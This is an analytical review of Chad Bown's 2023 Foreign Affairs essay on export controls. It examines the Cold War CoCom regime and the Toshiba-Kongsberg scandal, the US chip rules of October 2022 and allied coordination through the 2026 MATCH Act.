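# Chad Bown's "The Return of Export Controls" (Foreign Affairs, January 2023)

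## What the essay argues and the terms it uses

Chad Bown's *The Return of Export Controls* is a short essay on whether a country can protect itself by refusing to sell advanced technology abroad. The American journal *Foreign Affairs* published it on 24 January 2023, with the subtitle "A Risky Tactic That Requires Cooperation From Allies". Two events of the previous year prompted it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and 37 other governments limited high-tech exports to Russia. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration acted alone and banned certain exports of chips and chipmaking machines to China. Bown expected the China rules to have some effect, but not enough. He concluded that the United States cannot protect its own security by acting alone, much less that of its allies, and that effective controls will require the allies to agree to them and enforce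 them.

Bown is a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a think tank in Washington. Before writing the essay, he had also worked at the World Bank and the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He wrote it from outside the government, a year before joining the administration whose policy it criticises. According to Bown's *Curriculum Vita* (2026), he was chief economist of the US State Department from January 2024 to January 2025 and then returned to the institute.

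### The basic terms

- An *export control* is a law that bans the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence for it. One example in Bown's *Export Controls* (2020) is a US rule of January 2020 that required a licence to sell certain satellite imagery software anywhere but Canada.
- *Dual-use goods* have both civilian and military uses. (The legal definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* also takes in uses in terrorism and law enforcement.) A machine tool that can polish any large piece of metal can also polish a submarine propeller, which is how the Japanese company Toshiba came to cause the 1987 scandal that opens the essay.
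- A *unilateral control* is one that a single country imposes while other suppliers of the same goods do not. The October 2022 chip rules were unilateral when Bown wrote.
- A *joint control* is one that all the main supplier countries adopt and enforce together. The 2022 controls on Russia come close: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Months into Russian Invasion, Commerce Actions Making a Difference* (2022) names all 27 members of the European Union, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and seven others as partners with substantially similar rules.
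- An *extraterritorial control* is one that a country applies to foreign firms' sales of foreign-made goods, or enforces by penalising those firms. In 2020 the United States used its foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology, to stop chipmakers in Taiwan and elsewhere from supplying the Chinese company Huawei without an American licence.

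Real policies do not always fit neatly into these types. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023) describes how Washington built the coalition against Russia. The United States applied the foreign direct product rule to exports from all countries but exempted any country that promised similar controls of its own, and thirty-seven soon did. The best recent example of a joint control was therefore backed by an extraterritorial one. It would be wrong to attribute European governments' consent to this threat, because they had strong reasons of their own to act against Russia in 2022.

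### The economics behind the essay

The essay is mostly history and contains almost no economic theory. Bown had set out the theory in his 2020 paper in the *Duke Journal of Comparative and International Law*. That paper uses a simple hypothetical model with two versions.

Suppose that the United States is a "large" supplier of chipmaking equipment, meaning that the amount it exports moves the world price, and that selling the equipment abroad creates a real military danger for the United States and its friends. The danger falls on neither the seller nor the buyer, so neither takes it into account. Economists call this a negative externality, and the standard remedy is to act on the harm at its source. Here the harm arises only when the equipment is exported, since making and using it at home endangers nobody. A limit on production would therefore reduce harmless sales as well, and extra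 defence spending would only pay for the damage afterwards. A limit on exports is the "first-best" policy because it reduces only the dangerous sales. If the danger is big enough, the right quantity of exports is zero.

If equipment exports pose no danger, limiting them still keeps more equipment at home, where its price falls. American chipmakers gain from this, but American equipment makers lose more, so the country as a whole is worse off. A government might limit exports anyway if it cares more about the chip industry than about the equipment industry. Abroad, the price rises, and foreign chipmakers such as TSMC, the large Taiwanese manufacturer, lose more than rival equipment makers in Japan or South Korea gain. Economists call such a policy beggar-thy-neighbour because America's allies bear part of the cost of a political favour to an American industry.

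The shift grows if chipmakers learn by doing, so that each extra chip lowers their average cost. Cheap equipment then lets American firms produce more and improve, while TSMC produces less and its costs rise.

Restricting exports has limits as a way for a country to enrich itself. In the textbook case where a large country gains overall by restricting its exports, the gain depends on the revenue from an export tax. A ban raises no revenue, and the US constitution forbids export taxes. Bown concedes in a footnote that a ban will not generally leave the country that imposes it better off. That should reassure the allies a little, though it doesn't remove the political motive for restricting exports.

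The two versions look the same from the outside because in both, American exports fall and equipment becomes more expensive abroad and cheaper at home. The only difference is the size of the danger, which a foreign government cannot easily observe. Nobody may be able to foresee every use of a technology when it is sold, and a government that sees a threat often cannot reveal its evidence without exposing its sources. Past abuse adds to the doubt: in 2018 the Trump administration cited national security to justify tariffs on nearly $50 billion of steel and aluminium imports, although most of the metal came from Canada, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies in western Europe. American law also does not fully separate the motives, since the U.S. Code lists strengthening the country's defence industrial base among the purposes of export controls.

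Other countries' export controls raise the same problem. In 2019 Japan suddenly required licences for sales to South Korea of three chemicals used in chips and displays. All three were already on an international control list, so the requirement looked like ordinary security policy. The South Korean government saw it as punishment for a quarrel over wartime reparations and took the case to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO is badly placed to judge such disputes, because members accuse it of violating their sovereignty if it strikes down a security measure, and any government can use the same excuse for almost any trade barrier if it upholds one. Bown argues that without rules governments trust, each has reason to restrict its exports and to expect the others to do the same, which leaves them all poorer than if they had cooperated.

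The model only partly fits the October 2022 controls, because in it the United States limits sales to the whole world, whereas the chip rules limited sales to China. A ban aimed at China does not deprive TSMC of anything, and may even leave more equipment for it to buy. The Dutch and the Japanese stood to lose their own firms' sales in China if they joined in. The essay is therefore concerned with a slightly different suspicion, that Washington will define the controlled goods so that allied exporters give up more than American exporters do. Bown says the allies came to suspect this of CoCom, the committee in which they agreed on controls during the Cold War.

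### The argument in premises

Stripped of its history, the essay's reasoning comes to this:

1. Some exports do threaten the security of the United States and its allies.
2. Several allied countries now make the technology in question, so the United States no longer controls the supply.
3. If the United States alone stops selling, foreign competitors will fill the gap.
4. Washington cannot compel allied democracies for long, because their leaders have to persuade their own voters that the controls serve their own security.

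Therefore controls will be effective only if the allies agree to them and enforce them.

Bown mostly takes the threat as given. He mentions China's policy of enlisting private companies to modernise its armed forces, and the fear in Washington that Western technology was helping China build better missiles and drones. He does not try to show that advanced chips in particular are dangerous, and in the 2020 paper he had said outright that it was not his job to assess individual technologies. The essay gives readers who doubt the threat little reason to change their minds, but a trade economist can fairly leave that case to others, and hardly anyone in the American debate disputed the threat.

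The essay's best-supported claim is that advanced technology has spread to more countries. When the allies founded CoCom in 1949, Europe and Japan were still recovering from the war and the United States had a near monopoly on advanced manufacturing. Today, the Congressional Research Service notes, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands produce much of the world's chipmaking equipment. Many other technologies also have producers in several countries. In February 2020, the Trump administration considered stopping General Electric's sales of jet engines to China. Bown pointed out that Rolls-Royce could have sold China its own engines instead.

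When foreign competitors take over sales in this way, it is called backfilling, and it does two kinds of damage. The target still gets the goods, and the firm that obeyed the control loses revenue that would have paid for its next round of research. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls under Biden, gave the Senate the same two reasons for working with allies. Congress had already largely accepted the point in the export control law of 2018, where it stated that unilateral controls on widely available goods are generally less effective and set a three-year period for getting other countries to adopt new controls on emerging technologies. Bown reads this as an instruction to drop a control that no other country has adopted by then, but the text he quotes is weaker, since it provides that the agency "may determine" whether security still warrants keeping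 the control.

"Less effective" is a weaker phrase than "futile", which Bown uses for uncoordinated efforts at the end of his essay. The Congressional Research Service explicitly distinguishes the two, noting that removing one supplier from a market can still raise the price the target pays, even when others keep selling. The harm depends on whether the remaining suppliers make a close substitute and how quickly they can expand. The quality of substitutes was also central to Bown's 2020 discussion of TSMC. He wrote that a rule forcing TSMC to choose between American equipment and sales to Huawei was a bet that it would choose the equipment, and the odds depended on how poor the alternatives from Japan or South Korea were. A unilateral control can hurt its target badly for as long as American machines have no good replacement.

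The premise also assumes that export controls are meant to keep goods out of someone's hands, but governments sometimes have other aims. The United States bans the export of horses by sea for slaughter on moral grounds, and the ban serves that purpose even if other countries don't adopt it. It has also used controls to signal disapproval, sometimes hoping to persuade hesitant allies to join. If the October 2022 rules were partly meant to do this, the United States was not really choosing between acting alone and seeking agreement.

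I would put the least weight on the claim about compulsion.

The essay gives one paragraph to the claim that voters in allied countries will rebel against extraterritorial controls, and no example of a control that broke down for that reason. The closest case is a 1988 American law that threatened foreign violators of CoCom's rules with sanctions, but the Soviet bloc collapsed before the law could test the claim. There is also evidence against it. Kevin Wolf, who ran US export controls under Obama, said on Bown's podcast in November 2022 that some allies resent the reach of American law over their companies, while others "love it" because it does what they lack the legal power or political will to do themselves. Bown partly agrees, since he accepts that a government that can blame Washington may escape Chinese retaliation. He argues that the arrangement will not last, which may well be right,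 but he does not say how long it could hold.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that allied agreement is necessary. It would be sufficient only if China also could not make the equipment itself. The 2020 paper raised this problem, suggesting that American threats against Huawei and another Chinese telecoms company, ZTE, may have pushed Beijing to spend more on its own chip industry. The essay mentions that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, had reportedly produced advanced chips despite earlier American controls, but does not discuss whether a joint control would also lead China to spend more.

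### What the essay leaves out

The essay discusses missiles, drones and submarines but never mentions artificial intelligence. This is a little surprising, since the 2020 paper opens with a control on AI software and the US government cited AI when it announced the October 2022 rules (Thompson Hine, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls*, 2022). Eleven days before Bown's essay came out, the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, published *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023), a commentary that called the policy a mistake because it gave up long-term American leverage over Chinese AI development.

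Bown also does not estimate what the chip controls would cost. The 2020 paper did cite a study, commissioned by the American chip industry, that put the loss at tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue if foreign customers turned away from American suppliers. The industry was not a neutral source, since its own sales were at stake, but better numbers were hard to find. A 2000 Congressional Research Service survey of older research found estimates of the direct losses from export controls ranging from 0.007% to 0.2% of US output, and the longer-run effects on innovation were even more uncertain.

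It matters more for the argument that the essay does not estimate how long Dutch and Japanese firms would need to replace what American firms had stopped selling. Bown concludes that unilateral controls cannot protect American security in the long term. But if replacement took several years, a control that was bound to fail eventually could still have been worth the lost sales.

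## Controls agreed among allies: CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg case

Bown takes most of the essay's evidence from CoCom, the allies' export control committee during the Cold War. This history doesn't fit his argument neatly, because its main episode is the failure of a joint control. CoCom's members had agreed to keep advanced milling machines from the Soviet Union, but a Japanese company and a Norwegian company supplied them anyway.

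### How CoCom worked

The United States and six western European countries founded CoCom in 1949, and it began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. Japan and the rest of NATO except Iceland joined later. The members signed no treaty, and *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989), a law review study, calls CoCom a "gentlemen's agreement". Its members met in secret, partly to keep sensitive information from Moscow and partly to avoid opposition at home.

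CoCom's members kept three lists, covering weapons, atomic energy goods and dual-use goods. Adding a product required unanimous consent, as did granting an exception, which a government had to request before letting a company sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. A single member could therefore keep a product off a list or block another member's sale of a listed product. For the less sensitive half of the dual-use list, however, each government could decide for itself whether to allow a sale.

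CoCom could not punish anyone, and the national governments that enforced its rules did so with very different amounts of effort. By Wrubel's count, the United States had 620 officials working on export controls and Norway had six. Japan had thirty officials to handle 200,000 licences a year, and it had hired twenty of them only after the scandal.

In Bown's account, the allies agreed easily at first because they needed American money and had little advanced technology of their own to sell. Congress made that money conditional in the 1951 Battle Act, under which any country that let strategic goods through to the communist bloc would lose its American aid. The early consensus was backed by this threat and was never quite as easy as the essay implies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, traces the committee's secrecy and informality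 to allies who hesitated to take sides even in 1949.

By the 1980s Europe and Japan had leading manufacturers of their own. Washington wanted to lengthen the list of controlled goods. Europe and Japan wanted to shorten it, and they suspected the Americans of drafting it to spare American firms. Krige and Daniels (2023), in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, quote a 1984 memo in which the British computer maker ICL complained of "technological imperialism".

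It is harder to say whether it was justified. American exporters faced more controls than their allied competitors, since only 124 of the 214 categories on the US list matched CoCom's. But Washington was slow to answer its allies' requests for exceptions, and they thought the delays gave American firms a commercial advantage. Europe also had more to lose, since trade with the East made up 2–6% of the larger European countries' total trade, compared with 1.7% of US exports.

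One case in Wrubel's study shows how badly the system could work for a firm that followed the rules. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because French firms were already selling similar presses, for which France had not asked CoCom's permission. The US government asked CoCom for an exception, but CoCom turned it down because France had never admitted to the sales.

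The growth of allied industry can't fully explain such trouble. Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when Europe and Japan had already recovered from the war. Washington was asking for less by then, because it had largely accepted its allies' preference for a narrow embargo on goods of clear military value. Discipline broke down during the détente of the 1970s, when members, including the United States, sought thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved their missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, the other members did too.

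### The machine tools

The Toshiba-Kongsberg scandal is at the centre of Bown's essay, and he also devoted an episode of his podcast *Trade Talks* to it in January 2023. It began when John Walker, a US Navy man spying for the KGB, told Moscow that the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. The Soviets then looked for machines that could cut quieter propellers.

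According to Wrubel, the Soviet trading organisation Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, early in 1980, and Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine. Bown dates the approach to 1981, the year the parties negotiated their contracts. Toshiba had refused such requests before. Lind and Mastanduno report that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules, which means that firms in CoCom's own member countries were backfilling.

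The main contract was for four milling machines, each two storeys high, which together cost $17.4 million and could shape propellers thirty feet across. Each could move in nine independent directions, or axes, which let it cut very complex curves. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that guided the cutting and the software for designing the propellers. Engineers from Japan and Norway then travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install everything.

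CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had two axes and would go to an electricity utility in Leningrad, and the ministry's inspectors did not question this. Kongsberg gave a matching account in Norway. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists a second sale, in 1983, of four five-axis machines disguised as drilling machines. American officials later came to believe that these smaller machines had made the submarine propellers and that the larger ones were for aircraft carriers. Bown's 2020 paper wrongly treats the affair as an example of what happens without multilateral controls. The multilateral control existed, but two CoCom members failed to enforce it.

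Accounts of the discovery conflict. In the Japanese version, Wako Koeki's Moscow manager threatened in December 1985 to reveal the sale unless someone paid him, and wrote to CoCom when nobody did. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. Harvard Kennedy School dates the CIA's knowledge of the sale to 1986, and the public learned of it from a Detroit newspaper on 27 April 1987. On 1 July, members of Congress took sledgehammers to Toshiba products outside the Capitol. (Bown counts nine members and calls the products stereos, while Wrubel has ten members and radios.)

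Bown then contrasts Toshiba's $17 billion in annual revenue with the $15,000 fine from the Japanese courts. His figure for the fine is about right, but the comparison is misleading because the defendant in Tokyo District Court's *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988) was Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary about half owned by Toshiba Corporation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, prosecutors had run out of time to charge anyone with selling the machines. The court fined the subsidiary 2 million yen, about $15,700, for parts and software it supplied afterwards, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences.

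The main punishment came from the Japanese government, which barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London puts the cost at over $100 million, several times the machines' sale price. The chairman and president of Toshiba Corporation resigned, though Wrubel found no evidence that the parent company had known about the sale.

Nobody seems to know what the affair cost the US Navy. Bown cites an estimate of $8 billion for new ways of tracking submarines, whereas the 2020 paper mentioned hundreds of millions. One Pentagon official estimated the cost at $25–30 billion over fifteen to twenty years, and King's College London reports claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Soviets were also improving their submarines on their own, so it is difficult to say how much quieter Toshiba's machines made them.

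The investigations soon spread beyond Japan and Norway. Since the early 1970s, Kongsberg had worked with French, German, Italian and British toolmakers to supply the Soviets with equipment of possible military use, and inquiries in those countries found more offences. Bown concludes that few NATO members were enforcing their laws adequately. The United States had tolerated much of this. According to Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Toshiba-Kongsberg was the only evasion of CoCom's rules that drew a strong American response. They attribute this partly to the companies' shamelessness in not even routing the machines through a third country, and partly to American fears of Japanese competition.

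### The 1988 trade act and the penalty argument

The scandal broke at a bad time for American exporters. In January 1987 President Reagan had proposed making US export controls less restrictive relative to those of Europe and Japan, and in April the House of Representatives passed a bill with major reforms. By the end of the year, Multinational Monitor (1987) warned that the affair could push policy back towards a harder line. Reagan signed a much-revised Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act in August 1988.

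The act kept a surprising amount of the reform. It set up a process for removing many controls that only the United States applied and made licences cheaper and easier to get for those that remained, but it also punished foreign companies.

Senator Jake Garn wanted to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group for two to five years. Large American companies, including IBM, General Electric and Motorola, lobbied against this because they depended on Toshiba's products. Congress settled for narrower sanctions. Marks's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* describes a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, while Toshiba Corporation lost only its US government contracts for the same period. The Pentagon also wanted to keep buying Kongsberg's Penguin missiles, so America's need for foreign technology limited how severely it could punish the companies that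 supplied it.

The penalties for future violations were potentially much heavier. Bown writes that the act permitted the government to impose them, but under the U.S. Code's *Multilateral export control violations* section, the president "shall" apply sanctions for two to five years after finding a violation. The finding itself is left to the president. The sanctions also apply to the offender's parent company and subsidiaries. The attorney general could also sue the foreign firm for whatever the defence secretary thought it would cost to restore American military preparedness. If the $8 billion estimate was right, Toshiba and Kongsberg would have owed several hundred times the value of the machines under this rule.

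Bown argues that such penalties could have weakened CoCom, because they applied only to products on its list and every ally could veto additions. If the United States proposed listing a new machine tool, an ally that agreed would give up sales of that tool to the Soviet Union. It would also risk one of its companies breaking the rule, perhaps without the government's knowledge, and being shut out of the American market. The ally could avoid both outcomes by vetoing the proposal, and heavier penalties would give it more reason to do so.

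The Reagan administration used a cruder version of this argument against Garn's plan, warning that allies might become reluctant to take part in CoCom at all, and Bown repeated that version in 2020. The essay's version is more convincing, because a quiet veto is much easier for an ally than leaving CoCom.

The essay does not consider that penalties could also have had the opposite effect. An ally gives up less by restricting exports of a product if it can trust the others not to sell it, and Toshiba made its sale only after seeing the French cheat. If the threat of American sanctions had reduced cheating, the more law-abiding governments might have been more willing to agree to new controls.

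American anger did at least improve enforcement. Japan raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five, and in March 1988, five months before Reagan signed the act, The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* described much tighter controls. Two years later the National Academies still found Japan's system far more rigorous than before. But Japan was more strictly enforcing rules it had already accepted, whereas Bown worries about whether allies would accept new ones. He admits that nobody can know whether the penalties would have been disruptive. The Berlin Wall fell the year after the act passed, the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994.

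### The pipeline dispute

Oddly, the essay leaves out a better test of American pressure, which took place in 1982. European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union. It then extended them to firms in Europe, ordering British, French and West German companies to break their contracts.

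European governments were furious and told their firms to ignore the embargo and honour the contracts. Even Margaret Thatcher, a opponent of the Soviet Union, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and the French foreign minister asked whether this was the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. The United States eventually backed down, as Krige and Daniels recount.

The pipeline dispute supports the essay's claim about compulsion, since democratic allies openly defied an extraterritorial control and it collapsed within the year. But the allies had never agreed that the pipeline was a military danger, and they objected to Washington's use of export controls to punish Soviet conduct in Poland. In the Toshiba-Kongsberg case five years later, when it was plain that the goods were military and the sale illegal, Japan and Norway protested against the American sanctions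 but tightened their own controls. The two cases suggest that allies will tolerate a fair amount of American bullying over a control whose purpose they share, but very little over one they think is mistaken. This is close to Bown's view that leaders must be able to defend a control to their own voters as a matter of national security.

### Did the embargo work?

The essay is firm that uncoordinated controls fail, but it has much less to say about how well the coordinated ones worked.

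CoCom's controls certainly leaked. Using documents from a Soviet defector, the US Defense Department calculated that the American lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno cite this as evidence of how much technology the Soviets acquired despite CoCom. The calculation deserves some caution because the department favoured stricter controls and had reason to make the losses look large. It is also hard to reconcile with a 1978 estimate of two to five years by Maurice Mountain, who had directed the department's own export control work. Even if the 4–6 year figure is accurate, the lead might have shrunk further without an embargo.

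Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to hold the country back. Soviet managers risked missing their production quotas if they stopped to master a new technology. The managers of one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify that the operator should turn the valve three times counterclockwise with both hands. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all competing for the same IBM computer. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western production line, Western firms had moved on to the next one.

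Marks gives the controls much more credit, calling their role in the West's victory critical, and points out that Russia in 1989 looked like America in the early 1950s. But a badly run planned economy would probably have left Russia looking like that even without the controls. The economist Philip Hanson is more careful. Lind and Mastanduno quote him as saying that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint because it delayed Soviet military progress.

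If that is right, CoCom is weak evidence that agreement among allies is enough to make export controls work. It delayed the Soviet Union, which was unusually bad at using the technology it stole, and Chinese companies are much better at using such technology.

### Why Wassenaar is weaker

In 1996 a larger group of countries set up the Wassenaar Arrangement to replace CoCom. Bown finds it weaker because Russia belongs to it, decisions need unanimous consent, and its founders meant it to deal with terrorists and rogue states rather than a great power. CoCom also required unanimity, so that rule alone can't explain the weakness. But CoCom's target had no vote, whereas Russia can block additions to the control list and has obstructed updates.

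The essay leaves out another difference between CoCom and Wassenaar, which may matter more. A CoCom member could veto another member's sale of a listed product. Wassenaar's members agree on a list and exchange information, but each decides what to license. The arrangement also has no designated target countries. Its list includes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, but it does not oblige any member to keep them from China.

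## Controls imposed by one country: the US chip rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling China the most advanced chips, or computers built from them, without a licence, which it would usually refuse. It put the same restriction on the equipment and software that Chinese plants needed to make such chips. The threshold for processors was the 14–16 nanometre generation, which the leading manufacturers had reached in the mid-2010s.

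The department also barred "US persons", meaning American companies and individuals, from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. The ban covered servicing chipmaking equipment, which needs constant maintenance, so a Chinese plant could lose the use of machines it had already bought. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, reports that many American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other work. China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell 40% in November.

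Bown traces the rules to reports in July 2022 of SMIC's advanced chips and to China's policy of "Military-Civil Fusion", under which a sale to a private company might amount to a sale to the military. The American Journal of International Law gives another motive, which the essay omits. Three weeks before the rules came out, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but must now keep "as large of a lead as possible".

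Sullivan's aim matters to Bown's argument because it changes what counts as success. A control that only slows China down has mostly failed if its purpose is to keep chips out of Chinese missiles, but it has succeeded if its purpose is a bigger lead for the US. Allies may be less willing to bear the economic costs of a control with the second purpose.

### How the rules differed from CoCom's

| | CoCom | October 2022 controls |
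|---|---|---|
| Who decided | All the members, unanimously | The US government alone |
| Who else could supply the goods | Few firms at first; by the 1980s many in Europe and Japan, mostly in member countries | Dutch and Japanese equipment makers, whose governments had not yet agreed to similar rules |
| Size of the target as a trading partner | 1.7% of US exports; 2–6% of the larger European countries' trade | About 7% of US goods exports in 2022 |
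| How the rules reached foreign firms | Through each member's own laws, with US sanctions on violators added in 1988 | Through the foreign direct product rule |

The difference in trade probably matters most to the allies. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, made 29.1% of its 2025 sales, or about €9.5 billion, to Chinese customers. The figure is from ASML's annual report, as cited in Chen (2026), *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'*, an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper that had a strong incentive to emphasize Europe's losses. Probably few CoCom members had a leading company that depended so heavily on Soviet customers.

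Acting alone had the advantage of speed, because no ally could veto an item or spend a year negotiating its definition. Even Bown calls the timing of the rules a surprise.

### Backfilling: an invented example

As a made-up example of backfilling, suppose a Chinese plant orders 100 machines, 50 from American firms and 50 from Dutch or Japanese firms. Suppose also that the Dutch and Japanese firms can replace 40 of the American machines.

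If only the United States bans sales, American firms lose 50 sales, their rivals gain 40, and the plant is 10 machines short. If all three countries ban sales, the plant is 100 machines short. American firms lose the same 50 sales either way, so Washington has a strong interest in joint controls.

Joining is a much worse deal for the Dutch and the Japanese. Their firms would give up all 90 sales, the 50 they already had and the 40 they gained from the American ban. A unilateral control therefore gives the countries whose help Washington needs more to lose by joining, unless Washington can stop them from selling.

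Bown infers that the US-only control would hurt American companies "without protecting national security". That follows if a plant can manage without the 10 missing machines. But making a chip can take thousands of steps, and a plant that can't carry out every step produces nothing. If the 10 machines do a step that no other machine can do, the American ban alone stops the plant. The rivals would then lose their windfall too, since the plant would have no use for the other 90 machines.

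So the success of a unilateral control depends on whether rivals can replace *every* necessary American machine, and how soon, much more than on how many they can replace.

Real equipment falls between these cases. Tokyo Electron in Japan competes directly with American firms in machines that deposit and etch thin layers of material, and the Dutch firm ASM International competes with them in deposition machines. The American company KLA dominates the market for machines that inspect chips for defects. A plant without good inspection machines could still make chips, but more of them would be faulty and each good one would cost more.

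The clearest example of an irreplaceable machine is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML has never shipped one to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The first Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government to block a sale. This is good evidence that withholding a single type of machine can hold an industry back. It also supports Bown's conclusion, because Washington needed an ally's cooperation to withhold the machine.

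### The foreign direct product rule

Under the foreign direct product rule, American law applies to a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan and sells to China if the company made it with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. The company then needs an American licence for the sale. Selling without one risks American penalties, which could include losing access to the equipment the company depends on.

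According to the American Journal of International Law, every high-end chip has some connection to American technology. Foreign manufacturers therefore could not legally replace the American chips that China had lost. Dutch and Japanese equipment makers had more freedom in 2022, because they could in principle design machines without American technology and sell them to China. When Bown wrote, "unilateral" was therefore a fair description of the equipment rules but not of the chip rules.

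Bown argues against extending the rule to equipment as well, because he expects that voters in allied democracies will not accept such controls forever.

Bown concedes that the rule can shield allies from Chinese retaliation. China can punish Dutch companies if the Dutch government bans a sale, but if Washington imposes the ban, Dutch ministers can join China in protesting it. Public protests from allied governments are therefore hard to interpret, since a minister who privately welcomes an American control still has reason to denounce it.

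The case against Bown is that the threat of extraterritorial control can produce the agreement he wants. In the invented example, allies that stand aside can sell 90 machines only if Washington lets them. If Washington will apply the foreign direct product rule to their firms when they don't impose their own controls, they lose the sales either way. A government that passes its own control at least makes the licensing decisions itself. Washington applied the same logic when it offered exemptions to its partners in the 2022 coalition against Russia.

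This would be compulsion, but it would produce a domestic law that ministers would then have to defend as their own. We would have to look at past cases to judge whether such a law lasts.

### From the 2023 agreement to the December 2024 rules

Bown wrote that agreement with the Dutch and the Japanese had "proved elusive". The press had already reported in December 2022 that both countries had agreed to adopt controls of their own. On 27 January 2023, three days after the essay came out, the press reported a deal among the three governments, none of which published the text.

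Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. The Netherlands did the same on 1 September for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. Neither government named China in its rules. If this was meant to avoid retaliation, it didn't fully work. Days after the Dutch published their rules, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

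Nearly eleven months passed between the American rules and the Dutch ones, and ASML had licences to keep shipping some of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023. Chinese chipmakers bought what they could, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. The rise was partly stockpiling, but ASML was also filling old orders that it had been too busy to fill earlier. None of it was backfilling, since no American company makes machines of this kind.

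The stockpiling is a reason for joint controls, because Chinese plants could go on using the Dutch machines for years. But it doesn't show that Washington should have waited for its allies, since long negotiations before October 2022 would have given the Chinese time to stock up on American machines too.

American companies found gaps in their own government's rules. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had slowed the connections between its chips just enough to keep selling them to China. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department rewrote the thresholds to cover the slower versions. It also claimed authority over two older models of ASML's DUV machines, the 1970i and 1980i, if they contained any American parts and were going to advanced Chinese plants.

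Later events are the best evidence that pressure worked. In July 2024 the press reported that the Biden administration had warned allies it might use the foreign direct product rule if their companies kept supplying China. In September the Dutch government put the 1970i and 1980i under its own licensing. On 2 December the United States extended the rule to foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The extension covered machines containing even one chip made with American technology, which in practice means nearly all of them, so companies could no longer easily avoid the rule by designing out American parts.

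But Washington exempted equipment exported from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries. South Korea and Taiwan got no such exemption.

The sequence fits the case against Bown well, though it doesn't prove that the threat caused the Dutch decision. The Dutch also wanted their licensing powers back and had expressed their own security concerns. By the end of 2024, the two most important allies had controls under their own laws, and the United States had accepted those controls as a reason not to apply its own. This is fairly close to the joint control Bown had asked for, although the United States achieved it partly by the method he thought could not last.

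### The MATCH Act and the rules of November 2026

Under this arrangement, the allies' controls were still narrower than the American ones. In April 2026, senators from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close the gap. The bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If an ally did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to its companies' equipment. This would in effect set a time limit on the 2024 exemptions.

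It covers more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do, as well as repairs, software updates and technical support for machines already installed at the designated Chinese plants. Restricting servicing could have an effect sooner than restricting sales, because it would affect the machines that Chinese companies had stockpiled.

A scandal involving Nvidia, an American company, helped the bill gain support in the autumn, although the scandal had little to do with Dutch machines and the bill's main burden would fall on companies in Europe and Japan. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that the Speaker of the House saw a growing consensus for limiting chip exports after allegations connecting Nvidia's chief executive with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. Members of Congress pressed for at least four bills, including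 this one.

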